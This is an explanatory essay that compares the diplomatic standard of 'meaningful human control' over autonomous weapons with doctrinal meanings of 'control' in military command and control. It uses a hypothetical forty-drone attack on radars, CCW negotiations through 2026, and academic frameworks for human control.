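# Meaningful Human Control and the Military Meaning of "Control" in Command and Control

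## What are the two meanings of "control", and where do they meet?

Meaningful human control (MHC) is a proposed standard for autonomous weapons that would require humans to keep more than nominal control over weapons and individual attacks. Command and control (C2) is a much older military term for a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, along with the people, procedures and systems that make this possible. "Control" means something different in each term, and the difference causes trouble wherever software coordinates weapons.

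In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander orders an attack on the enemy's air-defence radars in a valley. Software divides the valley among forty drones, matches drones to radars as they come into view, and sends the drones in without further human approval. Two experts could agree on all these facts and still disagree about who is in control. One concludes that humans are, because an officer decided on the attack and answers for it, while the other concludes that a machine is, because it chose what each drone would hit.

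### Diplomats and soldiers

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, among others. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE is a negotiating body of government delegations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and academics also take part in its meetings, but only the treaty's parties can adopt rules.

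In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Automated Decision Research, tracks the results of that mandate. The wording about not prejudging was a compromise between states that want a treaty and states that do not. About 100 states favour legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, Reuters reported (*'Killer robots'*, The News International, 2026). When the CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, some countries objected even to the verb "negotiate". The parties settled on "elaborate" instead, the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

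Agreement on the phrase "human control" does not settle much by itself, because states that endorse it can still disagree about regulation. A transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September 2026, at which Austria argued that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia also called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

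Military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces organise and fight, pairs "control" with "command". Command is the lawful authority to decide and give orders, with responsibility for the result. Control most often means regulating and coordinating forces to carry out the commander's decisions, though definitions vary by country. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that MHC is not a recognised military term. He gives the example of "airspace control", which the US Department of Defense's dictionary describes as capabilities and procedures "promoting the safe, efficient, and flexible use of airspace". Controlling airspace in this sense means keeping aircraft out of each other's way, while the pilots fly them and someone else decides whether to bomb something.

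Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, from a Canadian peace research institute, credits the diplomatic phrase to Richard Moyes, a campaigner at the disarmament organisation Article 36. Moyes and his colleagues were worried about a human who merely approves what a machine proposes, or who never sees the individual attack. They were not writing about the coordination of forces. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the Review Conference, still uses their wording, calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

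### From the order to the strike

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The term used in the UN talks is lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the chair revised from session to session, characterised such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system still counts if a human has set the parameters of its targets.

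The forty drones fit that description, although the commander named the kind of target. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the GGE's talks, the chair explained how the final version handles such cases, according to a United Nations transcript. He distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attacking personnel have identified, from a category of targets within which the system chooses which objects to strike. A system that chooses within a category is still a LAWS. "The radars in this valley" is a category, because nobody yet knows how many there are or where they are. If the commander had pointed to three radars on a screen and assigned the drones to those, humans would have selected the targets. The chair also stressed that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for.

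Soldiers call the steps from detecting a target to checking the result a kill chain. A common American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the valley, a drone picks up a radar's emissions (find), works out its position (fix) and follows it if it drives away (track). The software then chooses that radar for attack and assigns a drone to it (target), the drone strikes (engage), and a second drone photographs the wreck (assess). The commander's decision comes before the first step, and the software and drones carry out all six.

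That decision passed down a chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates that carries orders down and reports up. Here the chain might run from the brigade commander through a battalion and a company to the crew that launches the drones. Each person in it answers to a superior, who is accountable for what subordinates do under orders.

However, orders can become outdated when the enemy moves or stop arriving when the radio fails, so commanders also issue a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine that mission command, in which superiors say what to achieve and subordinates decide how, is impossible without such a statement. For the valley, it could be: "The radars must be silent by dawn so that our helicopters can cross the ridge, and the bridge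 must stay open for refugees." A lieutenant who finds a radar parked on the bridge can infer that destroying it there would defeat part of the purpose. Software could follow a rule against striking near the bridge, but only if someone had foreseen the need and entered one.

A further set of terms describes where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of selecting and engaging targets. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012 and had its latest update in January 2023:

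- With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A pilot who picks out a tank and fires a "fire and forget" missile is in the loop, even though nobody steers the missile after launch.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, with a sailor at the stop button, would be an example.
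- With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages with no further intervention. The forty drones belong here.

The directive's categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. They don't cover the brigade commander, who started the whole operation but selected no individual target and watched no screen. So "out of the loop" accurately describes the drones but doesn't indicate whether anyone commands them. The labels also fit a single weapon better than software that runs many. In the Lieber Institute article, Zamani distinguishes munitions from what he calls operational systems, which can take over planning that human staff do today. Responsibility for a munition is comparatively easy to trace because a person activates it, but an operational system may leave a considerable gap between the human decision and the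 final strike.

### The law that both sides accept

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, gives diplomats and soldiers a common reference point. Three of its rules govern attacks.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. In the valley, they may lawfully target an air-defence radar but not the weather radar on the next hill. The law also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives this as one reason for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations.

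Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If a radar stands beside an occupied apartment block, someone must weigh the likely civilian deaths against the value of opening the helicopter route. The answer may change from one hour to the next, because destroying the radar can be very valuable before the helicopters cross but have little value afterwards.

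Precautions in attack are the practical steps the law requires of those who plan and carry out an attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The attacker's information was correct at launch but is wrong by the time the weapon arrives. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status is much less likely to change before the weapon reaches them.

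According to the GGE on LAWS draft, these obligations bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A commander who sends out the drones has to make the legal assessments, most of them in advance, and the valley will have changed somewhat by the time the drones arrive. Much of what diplomats want from "control" concerns the time between assessment and arrival. They ask whether the person who decided could foresee what the weapon would do, and whether anything could still limit or stop it.

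### From 2013 to November 2026

The talks have moved slowly, and their key phrase has changed. The table's source for the adoption of the GGE's final report is *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Article 36 calls for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in a paper on British policy | Lieber Institute |
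| 2013 | CCW parties agree to discuss LAWS in informal meetings | Digital Watch |
| May 2014 | MHC becomes a major term at the CCW discussions | Lieber Institute |
| 2016 | A Review Conference sets up the GGE | Digital Watch |
| 2017 | Formal GGE talks replace the informal meetings | Congressional Research Service |
| 2019 | The GGE and the CCW parties record a set of guiding principles | Digital Watch |
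| 2023 | The parties mandate the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument | Automated Decision Research |
| 2024 | The Dutch chair introduces the rolling text | Automated Decision Research |
| September 2025 | 42 countries call the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations | Automated Decision Research |
| December 2025 | The rolling text has "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | GGE on LAWS |
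| 4 September 2026 | The GGE adopts its final report, now with "control and human judgment" | EJIL: Talk! and United Nations |
| 21 November 2026 | The Review Conference agrees to "elaborate" an instrument over two years | The New Indian Express |

By the end of 2025, the GGE's draft no longer used the word "meaningful", although campaigners and the ICRC still did. The United States had never liked the word "control" either. Its directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require manual control of the weapon.

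### The claim to test

On this view, "control" in diplomacy means roughly what soldiers call "command". If so, the two experts in the opening case mean different things by "control". The officer commands the attack, which satisfies the diplomats. The software does the coordinating, which soldiers call "control" and the diplomats never meant to reserve for humans.

This has some support. Heather Roff, who helped Moyes refine the idea of MHC, has since objected to how people read it. According to Project Ploughshares, she thinks it has come to mean a physical control over weapons that nobody expects of weapons in general, whereas control over the use of force consists of "processes, rules and institutions". This is close to a description of a command system. Hepworth and colleagues go further, arguing that as robots become more autonomous, the human role moves "from control to command", so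 the standard should change too.

The Geneva drafts separate the two meanings less clearly. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS listed measures for ensuring human judgement and control, the first being that LAWS must operate under a "responsible chain of command and control". The military phrase is thus one part of the diplomats' requirement. Other measures were limits on the duration, area and number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A commander may order such limits, but being in command does not guarantee them.

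Two variations on the valley example show how command and diplomatic control could exist separately. In one, the brigade commander has full authority over the drones and accepts full responsibility, but nobody can predict what they will strike once they are in the valley. The attack has a commander but, on most readings of the diplomatic standard, lacks human control. In the other, a technician can shut the drones down at any moment but has no authority to order an attack or decide its purpose. The technician has one of the powers that diplomats count as control, but no command. How well the claim holds up depends on how much of the diplomats' list a commander's authority already covers. It also depends on whose doctrine one consults, since Hepworth and colleagues quote an Australian definition in which control is itself a kind of authority.

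## What does "control" mean in military doctrine?

Hepworth and colleagues quote the Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine on command, which defines control as the authority a commander has over "part of the activities" of subordinate units, or of units the commander doesn't normally command. This authority includes responsibility for carrying out orders. US joint doctrine, which all the US services share, defines control differently, and the Army and the Marine Corps each define it in their own way. These militaries use "control" to mean at least three things: a limited authority, a process of regulating forces, and information that flows back to the commander.

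The doctrines disagree much less about command than about control. The Australian doctrine lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. The US Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) bases all command and control on a commander's authority over subordinates, and says that anyone with authority must bear responsibility "in like measure". It adds that rank alone is rarely enough, because subordinates also respond to a commander's experience, reputation and example. US joint doctrine puts more weight on leadership and describes command as the art of motivating and directing people. A diplomat could read any of these as a rough description of the officer who is accountable for an attack.

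### A limited authority

Control in the Australian sense is useful because units often work for officers outside their own chain of command. Suppose a brigade lends its engineer company to a neighbouring force for a day to build a bridge. The borrowing officer can tell the engineers where and when to build, but can't promote their captain or break up the company. That officer has control of the engineers for this one task, while their own superior keeps command.

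NATO has several terms for such arrangements, including "operational control", "tactical command" and "full command". In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), Pigeau and McCann, two scientists at a Canadian defence laboratory, found NATO's basic definitions circular. The definition of command used the word "control", the definition of control drew on ideas from the definition of command, and the definition of "command and control" restated the definition of control at greater length.

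NATO agreed on a new definition of command and control in June 2017. It covers the "authority, responsibilities and activities" of commanders in directing and coordinating forces and in implementing orders, according to *Mapping of C2* (2020) by NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of expertise on the subject. Authority is again part of the meaning, but the definition treats the two words as a unit and doesn't indicate where command ends and control begins. The centre called it NATO's only commonly agreed definition of command and control, and thought it remarkable that the alliance had put it in a glossary for communication and information systems rather than in doctrine.

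These definitions fit poorly with the claim that diplomats say "control" where soldiers would say "command". That claim distinguishes deciding on an attack from coordinating the forces that carry it out, whereas Australian doctrine distinguishes a commander's whole authority from a part of it. If a negotiator asks for an identifiable person with authority over an attack and responsibility for it, an Australian officer could reasonably call that either command or control. Hepworth and colleagues interpret the Australian terms differently, associating command with leadership and control with execution. Their reading brings the terms closer to the American ones, although Australian doctrine still defines control as an authority, not merely a task.

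### Regulating forces

McGiffin (2024), a US Army captain who teaches at West Point, quotes the US joint definition in *Mission (Command) Complete*. Under this definition, control is "inherent in command" and means managing and directing forces within the limits of the commander's authority. It helps commanders and their staffs compute requirements, allocate means and integrate efforts. For a road march, that would mean working out how much fuel the column needs, which units get the trucks, and who uses the road first.

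Under this definition, control is part of command, so a commander who handed the management of forces to someone else would be delegating part of command. The phrase "humans command and machines control" therefore separates what joint doctrine keeps together. However, software can compute requirements and allocate means well, and the definition already allows the commander to have help with these tasks.

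The US Army separates "command" and "control" more sharply, after a period in which it hardly used them as a pair. Its 2012 doctrine replaced "command and control" with "mission command". The new term came to mean a staff function and a system of equipment as well as a way of commanding, so officers expected different things from it. The 2019 edition restored "command and control". Colonel Rich Creed, who directed the Army's doctrine writers, said in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that command and control was "still fundamental to the art and science of warfare".

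The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines control as "the regulation of forces and warfighting functions" to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. The Army considers command mostly an art and control mostly a science, since control deals with things that people can measure, such as movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of weapons. Control involves comparing the actual situation with the desired end state and deciding whether to adjust the plan to bring them together. Staffs give commanders their greatest support with control, but the Army insists that commanders take an active part.

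Commanders do much of this regulation through control measures, which range from a full operation order to a checkpoint or a line on a map. The most important is the boundary, which marks the area where a commander may act freely unless the order adds constraints. Someone else is in charge outside that area. A commander may let staff officers and subordinate leaders set many of these measures, but must personally decide some, including the commander's intent and the unit's mission statement.

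The Army illustrates the need for regulation with the German invasion of France in May 1940. German officers had a tradition of initiative, and some resented the routes their superiors had assigned them for the difficult drive through the Ardennes forest. They let march discipline slip, which threatened the whole column's timetables. On the second day, General von Kleist blamed the problems on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and warned that offenders could face the death penalty if conditions worsened. A few days later, at the river Meuse, the same army expected constant initiative from its subordinate commanders. The amount of control had to change with the situation, and on the march a commander had to use his authority to enforce it.

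Army usage comes closest to the language of the Geneva talks in its term "control measures". The Army lists compliance with the law of armed conflict among the purposes of these measures, along with reducing the risk of hitting friendly troops. An American officer who drew a line around the area where drones may strike would call it a control measure, and the December 2025 draft from Geneva counted such limits among its measures for human judgement and control. Here the diplomats' "control" overlaps with the soldiers' "control" as well as their "command".

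### Information that flows back

The Marine Corps manual rejects what it describes as the traditional view, in which command and control both run from the top of an organisation to the bottom. In its view, command is the exercise of authority, and control is "feedback about the effects of the action taken". A commander decides and gives orders, reports come back about what happened, and the commander adjusts. Feedback can come from any direction, and includes intelligence about the enemy and revised guidance from above. The manual describes this feedback as controlling command because it shapes what the commander does next.

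The Corps' online library still lists the manual, *MCDP 6* (1996), as current. A 2018 revision only made the wording gender-neutral.

The Marine Corps doctrine opens with a short story about a fictional operation, in which one episode shows how the feedback loop can fail. A lieutenant named Connors has orders to seize a hill after a five-minute bombardment that starts at 15:30. She sees that the hill is deserted and reports this twice by radio, adding that her platoon could walk up. Her company tells her to stick to the schedule because the battalion commander wants every unit's attack synchronised. The shells land on an empty hill, and the platoon takes it without a fight. The battalion commander had plenty of control in the traditional sense, since everyone did as ordered, but very little in the Marines' sense, because Connors's report reached the company and changed nothing.

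The Marines also doubt that anyone can be "in control" of a battle. They write that a gunner may be in control of a weapon and a pilot of an aircraft, but a flight leader doesn't directly control how the other pilots fly, and no commander controls the enemy or the weather. They compare good command and control to the cooperation of a basketball team rather than to a chess player moving pieces.

Other American authors combine feedback with regulation. The US Army lists feedback as one of four elements of control, along with direction, information and communication. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024), a paper by researchers at the Army's research laboratory and an Army battle lab, uses all four to define control as monitoring and influencing command action. Feedback and regulation are compatible in practice, since nobody can regulate a force without hearing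 from it, but they lead to different conclusions about the forty drones in the valley. If the drones send back pictures but can't receive orders, the commander has some feedback but can't use it to redirect them. If they follow their limits precisely but stay silent, the commander has regulated them but has no feedback.

### Structures that command creates

Pigeau and McCann began studying command and control in 1993. After a year of reading and interviewing commanders, they had found little agreement on what the terms meant, so they developed their own definitions. They define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission" and control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk".

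In this theory, control includes all the structures that militaries work through, such as standard procedures, rules of engagement, military law, equipment, sensors, weapons and even the chain of command. Feedback of the kind that a thermostat uses is one small part of it. The role of command is to invent these structures, start and stop them, and change them when they no longer suit the situation. Pigeau and McCann warn that control always has a drawback, because any procedure excludes alternatives that might have suited the problem better. They cite the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Vietnam, where a company commander in a firefight could have the battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, with the brigade and division commanders watching from higher up.

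The distinction between command and control depends more on what a person is doing than on rank. A person firing a rifle does both: deciding when to pull the trigger is command, and watching where the shots land and correcting the aim is control. If a second person tells the shooter exactly when to start and stop, that person commands and the shooter controls. A platoon commander who passes on a superior's order word for word is only controlling. A soldier who is cut off from the unit and improvises is commanding, even with nobody to give orders to.

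This theory supports a division between human command and machine control more directly than any of the official definitions. It rests on what Pigeau and McCann call a fundamental assumption, that "only humans command". They argue that only humans think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to turn adequate performance into outstanding performance. However, their definition of command already includes the word "human", so a machine that solved an unexpected problem brilliantly would, by definition, still not be commanding.

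### Who controls a river crossing?

An example makes the differences between the definitions easier to see. A brigade commander orders a battalion to hold a river crossing until noon so the rest of the brigade can withdraw over it. The brigade staff draws a boundary between the battalion and its neighbour, and a line beyond which artillery may fire without asking permission. An artillery battery from another unit supports the battalion, and the battalion commander may choose the battery's targets until noon. At dawn a scout reports enemy soldiers wading across a ford upstream. A company commander sends a platoon there before being told to, and the brigade commander then changes the plan.

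| Definition | Who commands | Who or what controls |
|---|---|---|
| US joint doctrine, quoted by McGiffin | The brigade commander, and the battalion commander within the battalion | The same commanders, with help from their staffs |
| U.S. Army | The same commanders | Commanders and staffs, using the boundary, the artillery line and the noon deadline |
| U.S. Marine Corps | The same commanders | The scout's report, because it changes what the commanders do next |
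| Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues | The brigade commander over the battalion, and the battery's own superior over the battery | The battalion commander, over the battery's choice of targets until noon |
| Pigeau and McCann | The brigade commander when devising and changing the plan, and the company commander when sending the platoon | The plan, the boundary, the rules of engagement and the chain of command |

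In the Marines' scheme, a scout who is a private with no authority over anyone supplies the control that the whole brigade needs, although the same private controls nothing under the Australian definition.

A machine could take some of the roles in the table more easily than others. A drone could replace the scout, and a computer could hold back any artillery mission short of the line on the map until someone gave permission. The Marine and Army descriptions of control would hardly need rewording to cover these machines, and Pigeau and McCann already count equipment as part of control. The battalion commander's control of the battery is different, because it consists of authority and of responsibility for carrying out orders. To transfer it to software, someone would have to decide that software can hold authority over soldiers, which is a question of law and military organisation more than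 of engineering.

### Fire control, airspace control, and positive and negative control

Officers also use "control" in narrower terms, such as fire control, which is the aiming and timing of a weapon's shots. The Marine Corps classes fire control, airspace control, and the coordination of artillery and other supporting weapons as mainly procedural or technical forms of command and control. Its manual mostly leaves these out and concentrates on the overall conduct of operations.

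McGiffin's description of an American tank shows where fire control fits in an engagement. Optics detect an enemy, the crew members talk to one another, a targeting computer and the gunner analyse the threat, the vehicle commander decides to engage, and the main gun fires. The gunner and the computer handle fire control but don't decide whether to attack, so software can perform a tank's fire control without choosing whom the tank attacks. In an autonomous weapon, software may do both jobs, so the term "fire control" is less informative there.

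Airspace control affects weapons indirectly. The US Army counts it as part of a ground commander's control up to a "coordinating altitude", a height that separates one set of airspace users from another. Its aim, as in the dictionary entry that Zamani cites, is to let aircraft and shells share the sky safely. An officer who closes a corridor to drones for ten minutes while friendly helicopters pass greatly influences an attack, but doesn't choose its targets and may not know what they are.

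Positive and negative control concern whether a weapon responds to the right people. Heather Roff, one of the developers of meaningful human control, quotes both definitions from US doctrine in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024). Positive control is the "assurance that authoritative instructions to military missions be carried out". Negative control is "the prevention of any unauthorized use". For a drone in a hangar, negative control would include the locks, codes and rules that stop a thief, a hacker or a lieutenant acting without orders from launching it. Positive control would mean that the drone takes off and turns back when the right officer orders it to. The two can conflict, because a weapon with many locks is more likely to be unavailable when it is needed.

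Roff uses positive and negative control to connect military doctrine with the law. She argues that a commander's duties under the rules of distinction and proportionality also have a positive and a negative side. Both sides depend on authorisation, meaning who may order a use of force and which tasks that person may delegate. In her view, most arguments about autonomous weapons are really about what may be delegated, even when people present them as arguments about technical reliability or human dignity.

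Positive and negative control cover less than the diplomats want. Suppose the brigade commander authorises an attack on "the radars in this valley" and a drone destroys a weather radar. No outsider launched the drone, and it was following its instructions as its software interpreted them. Whether the strike counts as unauthorised depends on how precisely the commander described the target. If the authorisation was vague, both forms of control could work as intended and the drone could still hit something that the law protects.

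### Must the controller be human?

None of these definitions explicitly requires a human controller. The Australian one comes closest, because it defines control as an authority that a commander exercises, and armies appoint people as commanders. The Army describes military operations as inherently human endeavours and expects commanders to take part in control, but it doesn't specify which regulating tasks a person must do.

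The Marine Corps discussed the role of machines most openly. It wrote in 1996 that some types of command and control, such as guiding a missile in flight, must happen so quickly and precisely that only computers can perform them. It reserved other tasks, such as devising tactics and strategies, for skilled and experienced people, reasoning that the human mind's capacity for judgment, intuition and imagination was far superior to the analytical capacity of the most powerful computer. Because this reasoning compares abilities, it can become outdated as computers improve, unlike a rule about responsibility.

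Pigeau and McCann's first reason for excluding machines from command has the same weakness. Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* that algorithms trained to direct military operations will probably discover strategies that humans have missed, as the program AlphaGo did in the board game Go. If he is right, flexible thinking won't separate humans from machines for long. Responsibility is a better way to distinguish them, because a machine's skill at finding strategies doesn't make it answerable for a lost battle or an unlawful strike.

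People who design future command systems already divide work between humans and machines in ways the definitions permit. McDowell and colleagues want a system that does more than assist humans but does not replace the staff. They expect technology to handle some simpler tasks alone, and they want artificial intelligence to speed up control by generating and selecting "branches", the contingency options in a plan. Human staff would correct the machine's proposals and make the final choice between plans.

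Hinote would have humans make the general decision to use lethal force and set its limits of place, time and type of target. Machines would identify the targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. But like van Creveld, Hinote uses "command" to mean the whole of command and control, so by his definition machines take part in command. Pigeau and McCann would classify matching weapons to targets under pre-set rules as control, and would reserve "command" for the humans who set the rules.

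## What does meaningful human control require, and how much of it is command?

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised in the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". This was hard to reconcile with doctrine his ministry had published in 2011. The doctrine described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. It called letting the aircraft fire based on its sensor data, without asking a human, "only a small technical step". According to the doctrine, this would be legal as long as "the controlling system", meaning a machine rather than a human, had properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles.

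In *Killer Robots*, Article 36 (2013) quoted both statements and asked the government to define "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It noted that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human setting some parameters of its mission, and thought this clearly insufficient. It listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects, and why any particular object came up as a target. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

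Later that year, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) added an often-repeated example. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is "in the loop" but doesn't exercise meaningful control. Civil society groups and some states soon took up the phrase, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out what control requires.

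Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, made a fuller attempt at this, with four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A human acts in time, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

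The background paper Moyes prepared for the same Geneva meeting links these elements to military vocabulary. Article 36 wrote there that control in the use of a weapon can be understood as "a mechanism for achieving commander's 'intent'". On this account, command supplies the purpose, and control makes the weapon likely to achieve it without causing unintended harm. The two are closely connected but different, because a weapon can fail to carry out a commander's clear intent.

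### How much must a human know and do?

The most demanding answer came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. Its 2014 standards required a commander to have full awareness of the target area and to be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. The commander also needed time to deliberate and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

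In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) objected that hardly any weapon has ever met these standards. Soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and even a thrown rock can't be called back. A definition that rules out most weapons in history, they argued, can't explain what is new about autonomy. They looked at how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and the missile then guides itself. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire at incoming rockets or missiles without a human approving each shot.

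Horowitz and Scharre considered human control meaningful in all these cases, and identified three essential components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators are trained to use it. The components do not include the ability to recall a weapon after launch.

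Their argument works well against the strictest standards, but it doesn't show that every new weapon resembles a rock. Someone who throws a rock knows roughly where it will land a second later, whereas Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and it attacks them without further human action. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that an enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital during those hours.

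Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher, derive their requirements for meaningful human control from the reasons for wanting it. The law of armed conflict requires a human "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Criminal law requires an "accountability attractor", a person whom a court could hold responsible for an unlawful attack. Human dignity requires a "moral agency enactor", so that a moral agent, which a machine is not, makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

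The amount of control needed to fill these roles depends on the weapon and the place. An earlier article, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, sets out five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- L1: a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects targets and a human must approve them.
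- L4: a program selects and attacks targets while a human can override it.
- L5: a program selects and attacks targets on the basis of a mission defined at activation.

L1 and L2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. For example, supervision at L4 might suffice for a system that only shoots down incoming shells. The forty drones are at L5. Their commander has limited them to one valley and one type of target, but Amoroso and Tamburrini consider such "boxed autonomy" insufficient unless the box is so small and the time so short that the choice of targets can be reliably traced to a human. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks passes this test, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

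The British Brimstone missile shows that armed forces sometimes share this caution. An early version could operate only autonomously, searching for targets inside an area the operator had designated. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the Afghanistan campaign, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a human select the target with a laser.

### One attack or many?

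Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks because the law is organised around them. The duty to take precautions, for example, applies to each attack. One attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some boundary in space, time or concept. Without one, a commander could judge a large operation lawful because of its expected overall outcome, even if some of its strikes were unlawful in themselves.

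The organisation feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the meaning of "attack". The longer and further a weapon can operate alone, the more events a single legal assessment has to cover. It argued that, in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer duration necessarily mean less control, because people and objects move and the commander's intent may change.

Military planners distinguish the tactical level, where units fight, from the operational level of campaigns and the strategic level of the war as a whole. Roff and Moyes place human control at the tactical level. In their view, an order from an operational or strategic commander does not satisfy the standard, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. Horowitz and Scharre do not specify a level. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement,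 a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot. Horowitz and Scharre regard all these decisions as significant.

A brigade commander normally works at the tactical level, so the order to attack the radars might count as a decision on one attack if the drones finish within twenty minutes. If the same order sent them across a whole province for a week, the officer would have just as much authority, but Roff and Moyes would say that human control was gone.

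### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on the philosophy of free will to ask what kind of control makes a person morally responsible for an action. They apply the answer to actions that people carry out through machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. The philosophers adapt a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system that reports whether children are present at a target tracks that fact if it would report children whenever they were there, and only then. This has to hold in a range of possible situations, not only the actual one.

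Their example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A drone could make the same kind of mistake if it had learned to recognise air-defence radars by the military trucks usually parked beside them. It might perform perfectly until some army trucks stopped at a weather station, which it could then mistake for an air-defence radar.

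*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between "proximal" reasons, which are close to an action, such as the intention to brake now, and "distal" reasons, which are further from it. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. For example, a drone that destroys a radar parked on the refugees' bridge has followed the order to strike radars but defeated the commander's wider intent.

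Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may hold them morally responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the driver's earlier, sober decision to drink before driving. In the same way, a commander who can't influence the drones after launch may still be responsible because of the decision to launch them.

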